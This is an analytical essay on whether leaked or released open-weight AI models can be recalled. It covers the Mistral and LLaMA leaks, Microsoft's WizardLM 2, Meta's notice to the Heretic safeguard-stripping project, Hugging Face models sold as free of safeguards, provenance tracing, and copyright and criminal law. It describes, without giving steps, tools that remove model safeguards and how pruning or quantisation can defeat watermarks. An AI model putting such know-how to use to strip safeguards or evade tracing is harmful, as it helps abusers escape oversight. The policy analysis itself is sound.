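In Hugging Face's *Ethical issue(s)*, a user proposed removing the model out of respect for Mistral's contributions to open research. Another user promised to upload it again if that happened, and a third was already sharing it by torrent. On 7 February, BarraHome reported 152334H's version as stolen in *Ethical issue(s)*, but closed the report the same day. Hugging Face's leaderboard also marked that version as "private or deleted". In *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf marked as private or deleted*, staff told TNTOutburst that the page lacked a licence label and that the leaderboard hid models with incomplete information,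 so the mark was not evidence of a takedown.

### The two leaks compared

| | LLaMA, March 2023 | Mistral, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leaked it | Unknown, but the files came through an approved applicant's link | An employee of an early-access customer, according to Mensch |
| What could help trace the leaker | A personal download link left in the torrent | A watermark and a short list of customers |
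| How the owner responded | Takedown requests to Hugging Face and GitHub | A public joke about attribution and no known takedown request |
| What the owner stood to lose | Control over a research model that it did not sell | Some sales of access to a similar, newer model |

Meta and Mistral had both given complete copies of their models to people they trusted, and when a copy leaked, both had a clue to its source. Meta got its clue by luck, while Mistral had marked its files in case of a leak. Neither company publicly named the leaker. Mistral may have dealt with its customer privately, perhaps by ending the contract or demanding compensation, so its relaxed attitude to the public copies does not show that it took no action against the leaker.

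Mistral responded less harshly than Meta, although it had more to lose commercially. It was a young company that sold access to its models, and people could now run something close to its best one for free. But the leaked model was old and quantised, and Mensch was already promising something better. Cautious businesses also had a reason to keep paying, since Mistral had not licensed the leaked weights to them. Meta had no sales of LLaMA to protect, but it had promised that only approved researchers would get the model, and doing nothing would have made that promise look empty.

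### Why Mistral left the copies alone

Mensch never publicly explained why Mistral did not pursue the copies. He may have thought enforcement was futile. By the time he confirmed the leak, others had converted and fine-tuned the model, and users were ready to replace anything Hugging Face deleted.

A takedown could still have limited the model's spread. Most people who made derivatives started from a single public page, 152334H's conversion, and an early notice could have made them look for another source. Hugging Face and commercial hosts would have had a reason to refuse later copies, especially those whose descriptions mentioned the leak. As with LLaMA, hobbyists would have kept the model, but fewer newcomers would have found it.

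It is more likely that the benefit of a takedown was too small to justify the drawbacks. Legal notices would have taken time, drawn more attention to the leak, and angered the developers whose goodwill had helped Mistral compete with much larger companies. Mensch made a joke instead, which got his company's name onto the page and won praise. The futility of a takedown and its drawbacks partly overlap as explanations, because smaller drawbacks are enough to deter an owner who expects a takedown to achieve little.

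Inaction would be much stronger evidence that a company considered enforcement hopeless if the leaked model were its newest, at full precision, and the company depended on selling access to it. Mistral had too little at stake for its restraint to show this, and Meta tried enforcement even though its leaked copies were no easier to recover than Mistral's.

Mistral also needed to consider only its own losses. If a leaked model helped criminals attack hospitals, the hospitals would bear much of the damage, but they could not send a copyright notice for weights they did not own. The developer might decide that a takedown was not worth the trouble, even if slowing the model's spread by a few weeks would be valuable to everyone else.

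## What it could mean to recall a model

People use "recall" both for getting back every copy of a model and for the much smaller aim of slowing its spread. The term covers at least five aims: destroying every copy, removing copies from the main hosts, switching off use, persuading users to move to a newer version, and identifying who holds or runs a copy. A developer can fail completely at one of these and still do fairly well at another. The developer's chances of success depend mostly on whether the weights have left its own machines.

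| Aim | Hosted model | Released or leaked weights |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying every copy | Possible, because the provider holds all of them | Practically impossible, and nobody could confirm it |
| Removing copies from the main hosts | Does not arise | Possible if the hosts cooperate, until someone uploads the model again |
| Switching off use | Possible at once | Possible only on services that run the model for customers |
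| Persuading users to move to a newer version | Unnecessary, because the provider can replace the model for everyone | Possible with users who want the improvement |
| Identifying who holds or runs a copy | The provider's records show accounts, though not always the people behind them | Partly possible for public copies, rarely for private ones |

### What changes once the weights are out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that there is no way to carry out a "wholesale rollback" of a model's copies once the public can download it. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can prove they have deleted every copy. Someone who receives a deletion request can delete the file, confirm this in writing and keep another copy on a separate drive. The developer can't tell this person from one who deleted everything, so even if every holder complied, the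 developer wouldn't know that the recall had succeeded.

The provider of a hosted model can easily switch it off. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its models for all customers after an order from the US government, as PJ Media's *Why Did the Smartest AI in the World Just Go Dark?* (2026) reported. A developer cannot do this to a model that people run from downloaded weights.

A developer could keep the ability to disable a model by withholding part of it. Casper and colleagues describe "split deployment", in which the user's device runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest, so the model stops working if the server does. They do not count this as an open-weight release, since the user never has the whole model. Split deployment is also slow, because the two machines must exchange data for every token. Attackers have found it easy to reconstruct the missing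 part of a model when that part is small.

Persuasion is the closest of the five aims to an ordinary product recall, in which a carmaker asks owners to bring in their cars for repair. Most owners want working brakes, and a company that answers customers' questions with an open-weight model will probably want a version that makes fewer mistakes or resists attacks better. Bengio and colleagues point out that businesses inherit the flaws of the models they build on and that the developer can't guarantee these businesses will install an update. Persuasion works better against accidents than against deliberate misuse, because a criminal who chose a model for its help with fraud has no reason to install a version that refuses.

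### Why a few remaining copies are enough

Suppose 10,000 people hold a copy of a model and 99.9% of them delete it. Ten copies remain. If each of the ten holders has a 5% chance of uploading the model again within a year, the chance that none of them does is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that the model reappears is about 40%. If only 99% delete it, a hundred copies remain and the model is almost certain to reappear.

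| Share of holders who delete the model | Copies left | Chance that the model reappears within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | practically 100% |
| 99% | 100 | 99.4% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 40% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 5% |

These numbers are only an illustration. They assume that every deletion is real, that the remaining holders do not pass on copies privately, and that each holder independently has the same 5% chance of reposting the model. In practice, people who ignore a request to delete a model are probably more willing than others to share it, which makes reappearance more likely. Reappearance also becomes more likely over time. With ten holders and a 5% chance each per year, the model has a 92% chance of reappearing within five years.

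Under other assumptions, the model is less likely to reappear. The holders' decisions may be linked, for example because one lawsuit frightens all of them. In the extreme case, where a hundred holders either all upload the model or all keep it to themselves, the chance that it reappears falls from 99.4% to 5%. Holders may also be less willing to upload. If fear of being caught reduced each person's chance of uploading from 5% to 0.1%, a hundred holders would have only about a 10% chance of bringing the model back. Discouraging people from sharing a model can therefore achieve as much as getting them to delete it, without anyone having to search their computers.

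Deleting a model can make it harder to get even if it keeps reappearing. Suppose 10,000 new people look for a model every month, of whom 9,500 look only on Hugging Face and 500 are willing to hunt for a torrent. While the model is on Hugging Face, all 10,000 can get it. Suppose Hugging Face then deletes it, but someone uploads it again once a month and each copy stays up for three days before the site removes it. The model is now available there for a tenth of the month. If people who don't find it give up, about 950 of the 9,500 still get it, along with the 500 who will use a torrent. The monthly total falls from 10,000 to 1,450, or by about 85%.

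The same takedown succeeds if the aim is to make the model harder to get, but not if the aim is to destroy every copy, because the number of people who hold the model still grows by 1,450 each month. And the 500 people the takedown does not affect may include those a government worries about most.

### Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM 2

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM 2, which they claimed was one of the most powerful open models to date. They deleted the model a few hours later, but by then several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, citing The Information, reported that the team had "accidentally missed" a toxicity test, which Microsoft required before release to check how readily a model produces abusive or hateful text.

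Microsoft could not have destroyed every copy of WizardLM 2, and in that sense 404 Media was right to conclude that the model could effectively never be removed from the internet. But Microsoft might have been able to clear it from the main hosts. It had deleted its own upload, which prevented further downloads from that source but did not affect other people's copies. To get those taken down, it would have had to ask GitHub and Hugging Face, and keep asking as new copies appeared. The company declined to comment, so it is unclear whether it tried.

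The case is therefore good evidence of how fast copies spread, but it tells us less about takedowns. People copied the model within a few hours, even though nobody outside Microsoft had any warning that it would disappear. The sudden deletion may even have made people more eager to keep it.

Microsoft had skipped a test but had not found a dangerous fault. Although it could no longer destroy every copy, it could still have tried to persuade users by running the test, publishing the results and, if necessary, offering a corrected version. People who had downloaded WizardLM 2 for ordinary work would have had a reason to take notice.

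### Meta's notice to the Heretic project

Heretic is a free program that removes safeguards from open-weight models. Its developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that users had made more than 3,500 modified models with it since its release in 2025, and that people had downloaded them 13 million times (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times, 2026). These figures are his own. Probably far fewer than 13 million people downloaded the models, because one person can download many models or the same model many times.

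In 2026, a company acting for Meta sent Heretic, an open-source LLM project, a legal notice about versions of Meta's Llama models. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reported that the exact legal claims were not fully public. Heretic complied, and said it was "recanting" its Llama derivatives and had removed all of them from the repositories it controlled, according to a summary of its statement in Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*.

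The statement's author, signing as "Chief Heretic", criticised the way Meta had developed Llama and did not apologise. The author also expressed the hope that AI would remain in the hands of "those who have always known what is best for humanity". Techyon seems to take this remark at face value, but it is almost certainly sarcastic. The project also announced a copy of its source code on Codeberg, a German site, and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any single company.

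The notice succeeded in removing particular copies from a main host. Meta could put pressure on the uploader, who was identifiable and wanted to keep the project running. In the LLaMA leak, Meta had no such person to pressure because the original uploader was anonymous. But the project could delete only its own uploads. It could not control Llama derivatives that other people had made with Heretic, and the notice did not cover versions of Google's models.

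The deleted versions were also easy to replace. Reporters at the Financial Times used Heretic to make an altered version of Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, and anyone with the program could do the same because Meta had published the original weights. Removing a derivative has little lasting effect if the original and the means of altering it remain available. To stop people from making replacements, Meta would have had to stop distributing Llama or get Heretic removed as well, and people already had copies of both.

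The Heretic Project still took the loss of a host seriously. In a discussion with users, it graded how well its work would survive an attack. It rated access to its models red, the worst grade, because almost everything was on Hugging Face, apart from a few models users had uploaded to ModelScope, a Chinese site. It rated the program itself slightly better because of the copy on Codeberg. One user warned that if GitHub removed the main repository, all the copies made within GitHub would be removed too.

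The project later put every official release of the program on IPFS, a network where users request a file by its hash and can get it from anyone who has it. Each release is 200 to 300 kilobytes, so volunteers can easily store it. The leaked Mistral model would be roughly half a million times as large in 16-bit form. Keeping thousands of models available without a large host would take far more storage and many more volunteers. The people who most wanted these models to stay online thought takedowns could have an effect.

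### One model removed, thousands left

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The uploader had advertised it as suitable for "offensive cyber", meaning attacks on computer systems. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same uploader's other models were still on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, which users could download after accepting conditions. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, and many remained in November.

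Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without safeguards does not automatically break this rule, because its maker may have intended it for research, fiction or legitimate security tests. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing the safeguards just turns a model into "an answering machine". Under this reading of the policy, Hugging Face removed the GLM-5.3 version because of its declared purpose. However, other models advertised for cyberattacks stayed up, and the company did not explain why it treated them differently.

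A policy based on declared purposes is easy to get around, because an uploader can give the same weights a neutral name and not mention attacks. Testing what each model can do would be more reliable, but Casper and colleagues warn that the number and variety of models make this difficult. Hosts would have to test thousands of models, with more arriving every day, and pay for the computing power.

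We can learn little about whether takedowns work from the thousands of remaining models, because Hugging Face does not appear to have tried to remove them. It could fairly quickly delete every model that carries one of these labels. Uploaders would probably then stop using the labels, which would make the models harder for both the site and casual users to find. Some would move to other hosts. The net effect is uncertain, and the single removal in October was too small a test to settle it.

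The dispute is partly about who benefits from easy access. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he saw a difference between that and offering ready-made versions to everyone. Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of its attempts. A skilled attacker could use the original model and alter it if necessary. Removing ready-made versions from Hugging Face could make a real difference to people without those skills, who depend much more on finding one.

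### Finding copies and their holders

A host can't remove a copy it doesn't recognise. Casper and colleagues discuss three groups of methods for establishing where a model came from: watermarks, "heritage inference" and "proof of training".

Some watermarks are patterns that special software adds to a model's answers while it runs, so anyone who runs the weights with ordinary software avoids them. Others are part of the weights, as Mistral's apparently was. Pruning, which removes some of the weights, can make a watermark undetectable, as quantisation can. Hobbyists often make several such changes in a row, but researchers have no standard test of how well watermarks survive the combination.

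Heritage inference tests whether one model was derived from another, and it needs no hidden mark. Separately trained models usually start from different random numbers, so their weights at matching positions have no particular relation. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy still resembles its parent. A statistical test can measure this resemblance and estimate how likely it would be if the models were unrelated.

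Methods for tracing a model's origin work best when the model has a single parent. According to Casper and colleagues, the problem of merged models remains largely unsolved, and existing methods can't reliably measure how much each parent contributed. Distilled models are also difficult to trace because their weights are new. Newer research compares models' answers rather than their weights, which could help with distillation. All of this would be harder if someone deliberately disguised a model's origin.

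With current methods, mapping the origins of every model on Hugging Face would require millions of comparisons. A developer that wants to recall one model has fewer comparisons to make, because it only needs to compare each public model with its own. But even a small error rate would cause many false alarms, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) puts the number of models on the site at more than two million. A test that wrongly flagged one unrelated model in a thousand would produce about 2,000 false alarms. If the site also held 100 real copies and the test found them all, about 95% of the flagged models would still be unrelated. Hugging Face would need a much more accurate test to delete models automatically, or people would have to check the results first.

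With proof of training, a developer uses cryptography to show that it trained a model in a particular way, for example without certain harmful data. This could help customers decide whether to trust a model, but it would not help anyone find copies of a leaked one. It also takes too much computation to use on models with billions of parameters.

None of these methods identifies the people who hold a model. A test may show that a file on Hugging Face descends from LLaMA, but the investigator needs the site's records to learn who uploaded it, and those may contain only a false name and an email address. Torrent users can see the internet addresses of others sharing the same file, so an investigator could join the torrent and record them. But an address identifies only an internet connection, which several people may share, and the investigator would miss people who finished downloading earlier.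 Someone who received the model on a portable drive and runs it offline leaves no such trace.

Developers of open-weight models rarely mention provenance methods. Casper and colleagues found no mention of them in the published documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025 and six image and video models. The researchers caution that a developer may use a method without reporting it, and a developer that relies on a secret watermark has a reason not to disclose it. But if most developers use no such method, they will find it hard to recognise altered copies of their models later.

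### How much takedowns reduce access

A takedown could be futile because it fails to eliminate a model or because it makes no useful difference to who can get it. The evidence for the first is very strong. Recovering every copy of LLaMA, WizardLM 2 or the leaked Mistral model became impossible, and no known method can find or disable copies on private machines.

The evidence for the second is much weaker. Bengio and colleagues write that removal from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face makes copies harder for some people to find and is a "significant barrier" to many casual malicious users, though motivated users can still get a model if someone has stored it or uploaded it elsewhere. Casper and colleagues also think that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible. These are informed judgements, but neither group gives a figure for the reduction in downloads.

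The failed takedowns described so far do not show what would happen if the largest hosts quickly removed a model and kept removing new uploads. Meta acted against some copies of LLaMA while others could still be found through a search, and its notice to GitHub concerned a download script. Microsoft may never have asked anyone to remove WizardLM 2. These cases show that a model remains available when efforts to remove it are incomplete.

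Researchers could measure at least part of a takedown's effect. *Economies of Open Intelligence* comes with weekly download figures for 851,000 models on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. If these include models that the site later deleted, a researcher could compare downloads before and after a takedown, counting any re-uploaded copies. They would also need to compare the result with similar models over the same weeks, because most models lose users anyway when better ones appear. The data covers the period of the LLaMA leak and WizardLM 2, but not the removals of 2026.

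Such a study would miss downloads from torrents, ModelScope and private servers, so a move to other sources could look like a real decline. Download counts also would not show who stopped or what they had planned to do. A 90% fall could prevent most of the harm from harassment or crude fraud, where the damage grows with the number of users, but it might do nothing to prevent an attack that needs only one capable group.

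## What the law can do about copies and the people who hold them

A developer whose model has leaked can act against the leaker, the uploader, or anyone who hosts, downloads or uses the files. Its legal position gets weaker with each step away from the leaker, because the later holders never promised the developer anything. Governments can go further by making it a crime to hold or import a model.

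### The leaker

Most leakers have broken an agreement. Applicants for Meta's weights accepted a licence, and Mistral's early customers presumably signed contracts, so either company could have sued anyone who accepted its terms and then shared the weights.

The companies might also have sued over a trade secret. Under US law, information qualifies if it is valuable because it is not generally known and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, according to Sidley Austin lawyers in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide. Weights on a company's own servers can meet this test, but they are protected only while they remain secret.

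Once the weights are on a torrent, anyone can get them, so they are no longer secret. The developer can still claim compensation from the leaker, who disclosed them while they were secret, but its case is much weaker against someone who downloads the files months later. If only part of the secret leaks, the rest can stay protected. Mistral's original 16-bit weights could still be a trade secret, because nobody can recover them from the quantised files that leaked. However, the company might have struggled to show that it had guarded the model carefully, because Mensch had written that Mistral distributed it "quite openly".

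Even if a developer sued a leaker and won, few individuals could pay for the loss of a commercial model. Such lawsuits are mainly useful as a warning to other people with access to the weights.

### Uploaders and hosts

Uploaders are often anonymous, so developers usually turn to the host. In the United States, their main tool is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. As GitHub explains in its guide to the law, a single infringement can cost up to $150,000 in damages, but a host is not liable for its users' uploads if it follows the law's takedown procedure. On GitHub, the procedure has five steps:

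1. The copyright owner checks that it owns the work, that the copy is unauthorised and that the use is not "fair use", an exception that allows some copying without permission.
2. The owner sends a notice, under penalty of perjury. GitHub checks that the notice is complete, publishes it without personal details and passes it to the user.
3. If the notice covers a whole repository, GitHub disables the repository. If it covers only some files, the user first gets about one business day to change or delete them.
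4. The user can send a counter-notice, which states that the removal was a mistake. GitHub passes it to the owner.
5. The owner has 10 to 14 days to show that it has filed a lawsuit. Otherwise, GitHub restores the material.

The first three steps are quick because the owner does not have to prove its claim. GitHub does not investigate whether the owner has a copyright, so Meta could get hundreds of repositories disabled in 2023 even though no court had ruled on whether copyright covers model weights.

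After a counter-notice, the developer has to sue to keep the material offline. The court might decide that the developer has no copyright in its weights, which would undermine every later notice. According to Chambers, the owner of a US work must generally register it before suing, and the Copyright Office might refuse the registration. A developer may therefore prefer to let one repository go back online.

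An anonymous uploader may accept a takedown even if the copyright claim is weak, because disputing it requires a counter-notice with the uploader's name and address. GitHub may give the complete counter-notice to the copyright owner.

The takedown procedure works only for copyright complaints. A developer can't use it to report that a model contains trade secrets, and a member of the public can't use it to report that a model is dangerous. It also needs a host that can receive the notice, which a torrent doesn't have.

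### Whether copyright covers weights

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably does not protect model weights. Their first reason is that US copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the Copyright Office compared people who prompt an AI system to clients who give instructions to an artist, because the system determines how the result looks. Henderson and Lemley think training is similar, since engineers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of individual weights.

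A federal appeals court has since confirmed that copyright requires a human author in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a computer-generated picture, according to Penn Libraries' guide to AI copyright cases. But Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the author, whereas a developer would name its engineers and argue that their decisions shaped the model. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models weights protected databases* (2024), which looks at European law, accepts that such high-level control might be enough, but notes that the results of training are often unpredictable and impossible to interpret.

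The second objection is that weights are functional. US copyright does not protect a process or method of operation, and weights are numbers that a computer uses in a calculation. The best counter-argument is an analogy to ordinary software. In 1983, a US appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* that copyright covers object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though people can't easily read it. Someone who downloads a model also copies the whole file, not just a useful feature. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is translated from something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

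The related doctrine of merger denies protection where an idea can be expressed in only one way. Kluwer Copyright Blog applies it to weights because each one is a simple instruction that can be expressed only as a number. This argument is stronger for a single weight than for a whole model. Two developers can train models of similar ability with completely different weights, so there are many ways to express a good language model. But developers don't choose between these ways creatively. The differences come largely from random starting numbers and the training process, so the problem of authorship remains even if the merger argument fails.

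Developers could also claim that weights are a database. The United States has no special right in databases, and copyright covers a collection only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively. The European Union has a database right, which rewards investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. But EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means almost nothing without the others.

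Whether copyright protects model weights was still an open question in September 2026. Lawyers at Sidley Austin wrote in Chambers that no US decision had "squarely established" copyright in weights as of mid-2026. They thought weights were unlikely to qualify, and named trade secrets and contracts as the main protection. The Copyright Office's 2025 report on the copyrightability of AI material covers what models produce. It supports the argument about human authorship by analogy but does not settle the status of weights.

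Authors and publishers might have a claim even if developers don't. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so the weights may contain copies of other people's books or pictures. *Position* (2026), a paper on infringement during training, argues that weights can be infringing copies because they are stable files from which someone can recover the original work. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds the US statute unclear on this point, but accepts that a work could be "fixed" in weights if people can reliably reproduce it from them. If courts agreed, a novelist might be able to demand the removal of a leaked model even when its developer could not. Developers are unlikely to encourage this argument because it would also apply to the copies on their own servers.

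### Downloaders and users

If copyright covered weights, anyone who copied them without permission could be liable, including a stranger who had never seen the licence. Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who gets LLaMA from a torrent has made no agreement with Meta. Henderson and Lemley point out that open-source licences have the same weakness, since they depend on copyright to be enforceable against people who never dealt with the owner.

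Even a signed agreement may be unenforceable, because some US courts hold that federal copyright law overrides a contract that forbids copying something copyright does not protect. Other courts are more willing to enforce such contracts. In a dispute over Anthropic's alleged collection of Reddit posts to train Claude, a federal court in California ruled that copyright law did not override Reddit's contract and other state-law claims, according to Mondaq's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not*. The court sent the case back to state court without deciding whether Anthropic had broken any contract. The ruling could help a developer against a customer who accepted its terms, but not against a stranger who downloaded a leak.

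The California AI Transparency Act shows the limits of relying on licences. Under the Act, developers must require licensees to keep a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. Revocation gives the developer a clearer case against a known licensee, but it does not delete the weights, and it cannot be used against someone who has a leaked copy and no licence.

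By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, even though people were using open image models such as Stable Diffusion to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, which the licences generally prohibited. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue website operators who had adapted open models for this purpose. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators ban harmful uses than leave companies to write and enforce the rules.

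Laws against harmful uses of a model avoid most of the problems with copyright and contracts. A prosecutor who charges someone with fraud does not have to prove who owns the model that wrote the scam messages. UK law punishes people for making or possessing child sexual abuse images, including realistic computer-generated ones, as Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains. These laws apply to hosted, open-weight and leaked models, but usually only after someone has used one to do harm.

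### The UK offence of possessing an image generator

The UK has extended its criminal law on child sexual abuse images to cover the tools that make them. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making or adapting a "thing" to create these images, or to help someone create them. It also criminalises possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. The definition includes programs and electronic information, so it covers model weights. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

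A person who received the tool without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. So does a person who did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. The defendant has to prove either defence. The law makes exceptions for criminal investigations, the intelligence services and the regulator Ofcom. A host commits no offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out.

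The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions came into force that June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The government decides when the others take effect. In late July, the official legislation website still listed section 72 as not in force.

The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model to do. The Home Office's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this material, for instance by training them on abuse images, and not AI developers. An ordinary image model would therefore remain legal even if an offender could misuse it. The factsheet also describes a web page that linked to models of 128 named victims. Such models have no plausible legitimate use outside law enforcement and safety research.

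The same approach would be much harder to apply to a leaked language model. Most people who downloaded LLaMA wanted to experiment with it or build a chatbot. An offence that covered all of them would punish many harmless users, and limiting it to models adapted for crime would mean it did not cover the original. Some holders would not know what they had, as with Garcia and Jollard's mislabelled merge of leaked Mistral weights. Under rules like the UK's, anyone who used that merge would have to prove they had no cause for suspicion.

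Possession offences can also obstruct safety work. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology acknowledged that developers could not test whether their models produced abuse images, because creating or possessing the images was a crime. The government decided to let ministers authorise particular companies and charities to run the tests. A ban on holding other dangerous models would need similar exceptions, and independent researchers might struggle to get permission.

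### Senator Hawley's import ban

Josh Hawley, who had co-signed the letter to Zuckerberg about LLaMA, proposed a much broader law in January 2025. His bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, would ban imports of AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced" in China, starting 180 days after it became law. It defines this technology as anything that could contribute to AI capabilities. His office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, described the bill as following the release of DeepSeek, a low-cost Chinese model whose weights anyone could download.

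The bill takes its criminal penalties from US export law, which allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. These would apply only to people who broke the ban wilfully, but others who broke it could face civil penalties. Americans might face prison for downloading DeepSeek, as some commentators concluded, but this is not certain because the bill defines exports and not imports. The Commerce Department, in its regulations, or a court would have to decide whether a download counts as an import.

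The proposed ban would also have large gaps. It would prohibit importing a model but not possessing one, so people could download Chinese models during the 180 days and keep them. If an American fine-tuned a Chinese model and shared the result with other Americans, it is unclear whether the new model would count as produced in China, and sharing it within the country would not be an import.

Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warned that Hawley's bill could damage American innovation and technical leadership. The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day he introduced it, and PolicyRisk's page on the bill showed no further progress at the end of August 2026. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

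### What it would take to find private copies

To enforce a ban strictly, a government would have to find copies on private machines. The UK's new border powers give an idea of what this involves. Under the 2026 Act, officers who reasonably suspect that a traveller's device contains child sexual abuse material can make the traveller unlock it. According to the Home Office factsheet, software then takes about 15 seconds to compare the files on the device with a police database of known material. A traveller who refuses without a good reason commits an offence, and officers can seize the device and copy everything on it.

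The quick scan reveals little about innocent travellers because it only looks for files the police already know. It also misses all new material, which would be a serious weakness with AI models because altered copies no longer match the original's hash. To recognise them, the software would have to identify every model on the device and compare its weights with those of the banned one. At 500 MB per second, just reading a 130 GB model would take more than four minutes. The search would also expose lawful models, including confidential ones that belong to a traveller's employer.

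Border searches rely on suspicion of a particular person, which seems to make them productive. In trials, over 80% of travellers agreed to a search when officers asked, and 70% of the 44 devices examined produced useful intelligence. A search for leaked weights would usually lack a particular suspect, because someone who runs LLaMA at home behaves much like someone who runs a legal model or plays computer games.

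Cloud companies could look for copies on their own machines. The UK already requires some online platforms to report child sexual abuse content that they detect to the National Crime Agency, as Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports* describes. A similar duty for model weights could catch people who rent storage or processors. But companies would have to inspect their customers' private storage unless the duty covered only files that were already public. People could also encrypt their files or keep them at home to avoid detection.

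The authorities could also monitor downloads by recording the internet addresses of people sharing a torrent and asking internet providers for their names. Music companies have used such records to put pressure on providers. In 2022, a jury awarded them about $47 million against Grande Communications for failing to disconnect customers who repeatedly infringed copyright, according to Plagiarism Today. Grande appealed. Monitoring a public torrent affects only the people who use it, but monitoring all downloads would mean inspecting everyone's traffic, and encryption would hide much of the content.

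Strict enforcement after release can therefore intrude on far more people than control before release. A rule that a developer must test its model or secure its servers applies to one company, which knows it has the model. A serious attempt to find every leaked copy would require access to the devices, storage and internet traffic of many people, most of whom have no copy. Milder measures, such as takedowns from public sites, involve no such searches. But control before release can deprive researchers and businesses of models they would have used lawfully.

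### Deterrence without searches

Supporters of possession offences can reply that laws work without police searching every home. Most people and companies obey a law because they have something to lose. A business that learns a model is illegal will probably delete it, and a large host will refuse to store it. Police may also find a banned model while investigating something else. If officers seize a suspect's computer over abuse images, for example, the new UK offence would let prosecutors add a charge for the tool that made them.

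Other offences in the same Act partly test this argument. On 6 November 2026, possessing certain kinds of extreme pornography became illegal in England and Wales. Because possession is a continuing act, people had to delete images they had saved legally before that date, including copies in cloud storage, as IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* reported. The government had published guidance three weeks earlier, according to The Indian Express' *UK to ban porn depicting strangulation, incest from November 6* (2026). A law on model weights could work the same way, with a deadline for deletion and no plan to check every device.

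It is too early to know how many people deleted anything. Sarah Turner, a detective with West Mercia Police, expected compliance to be hard to monitor, according to UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, which summarised a report in The Guardian. Gerard Smith, who heads her unit, thought officers had to concentrate on distributors. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, wanted the government to focus on cleaning up pornography sites, and worried about false claims that the law let the government monitor private phones.

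The longer history of laws against child sexual abuse images offers mixed evidence. Possession has been illegal in England and Wales for decades and carries enormous social stigma, yet police there arrest about 1,000 people a month for online child sexual offences, and Smith said the number was rising significantly. Many people are not deterred, but that does not mean the law has failed. There might be far more offenders without it, and arrests can also rise when police get better at finding them.

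For AI models, deterrence would probably work best on people who might share a copy publicly. As the earlier example of a hundred holders showed, fear of being caught can make a model much less likely to reappear even if nobody deletes their copy. A possession offence could create some of that fear, since uploading a model would reveal that the person had it. But a ban on sharing could have much the same effect without criminalising every hobbyist who keeps a copy private. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* itself takes this approach to "nudification" tools, which create fake nude pictures of real people. Its section on intimate image generators targets those who make or supply the tools.

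A possession offence would do least to deter the people who pose the greatest danger. Someone who plans a major attack with an AI model already risks a long prison sentence, so a few more years for holding the weights would make little difference. The offence could still allow the police to arrest that person before the attack, but only if the police already had some reason to investigate.

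## Control at the developer, before release

Before release, a government can require a developer to guard its servers better or, at the other extreme, forbid it to publish the model. How hard such a rule is to enforce depends largely on what the developer wants. Meta did not want LLaMA on 4chan, so a security rule would have required it to do more of what it already had reason to do. A company that wants to publish its weights loses something if the law stops it, and so do the people who would have used them.

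### Securing the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should withstand.

| Security level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders |
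| 4 | Routine operations by states with strong cyber forces |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The researchers thought that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years and help from national security agencies. They mostly advised developers to reduce exposure by keeping few copies of the weights, giving few people access to them, and having everyone else use the model through an interface that doesn't reveal the files.

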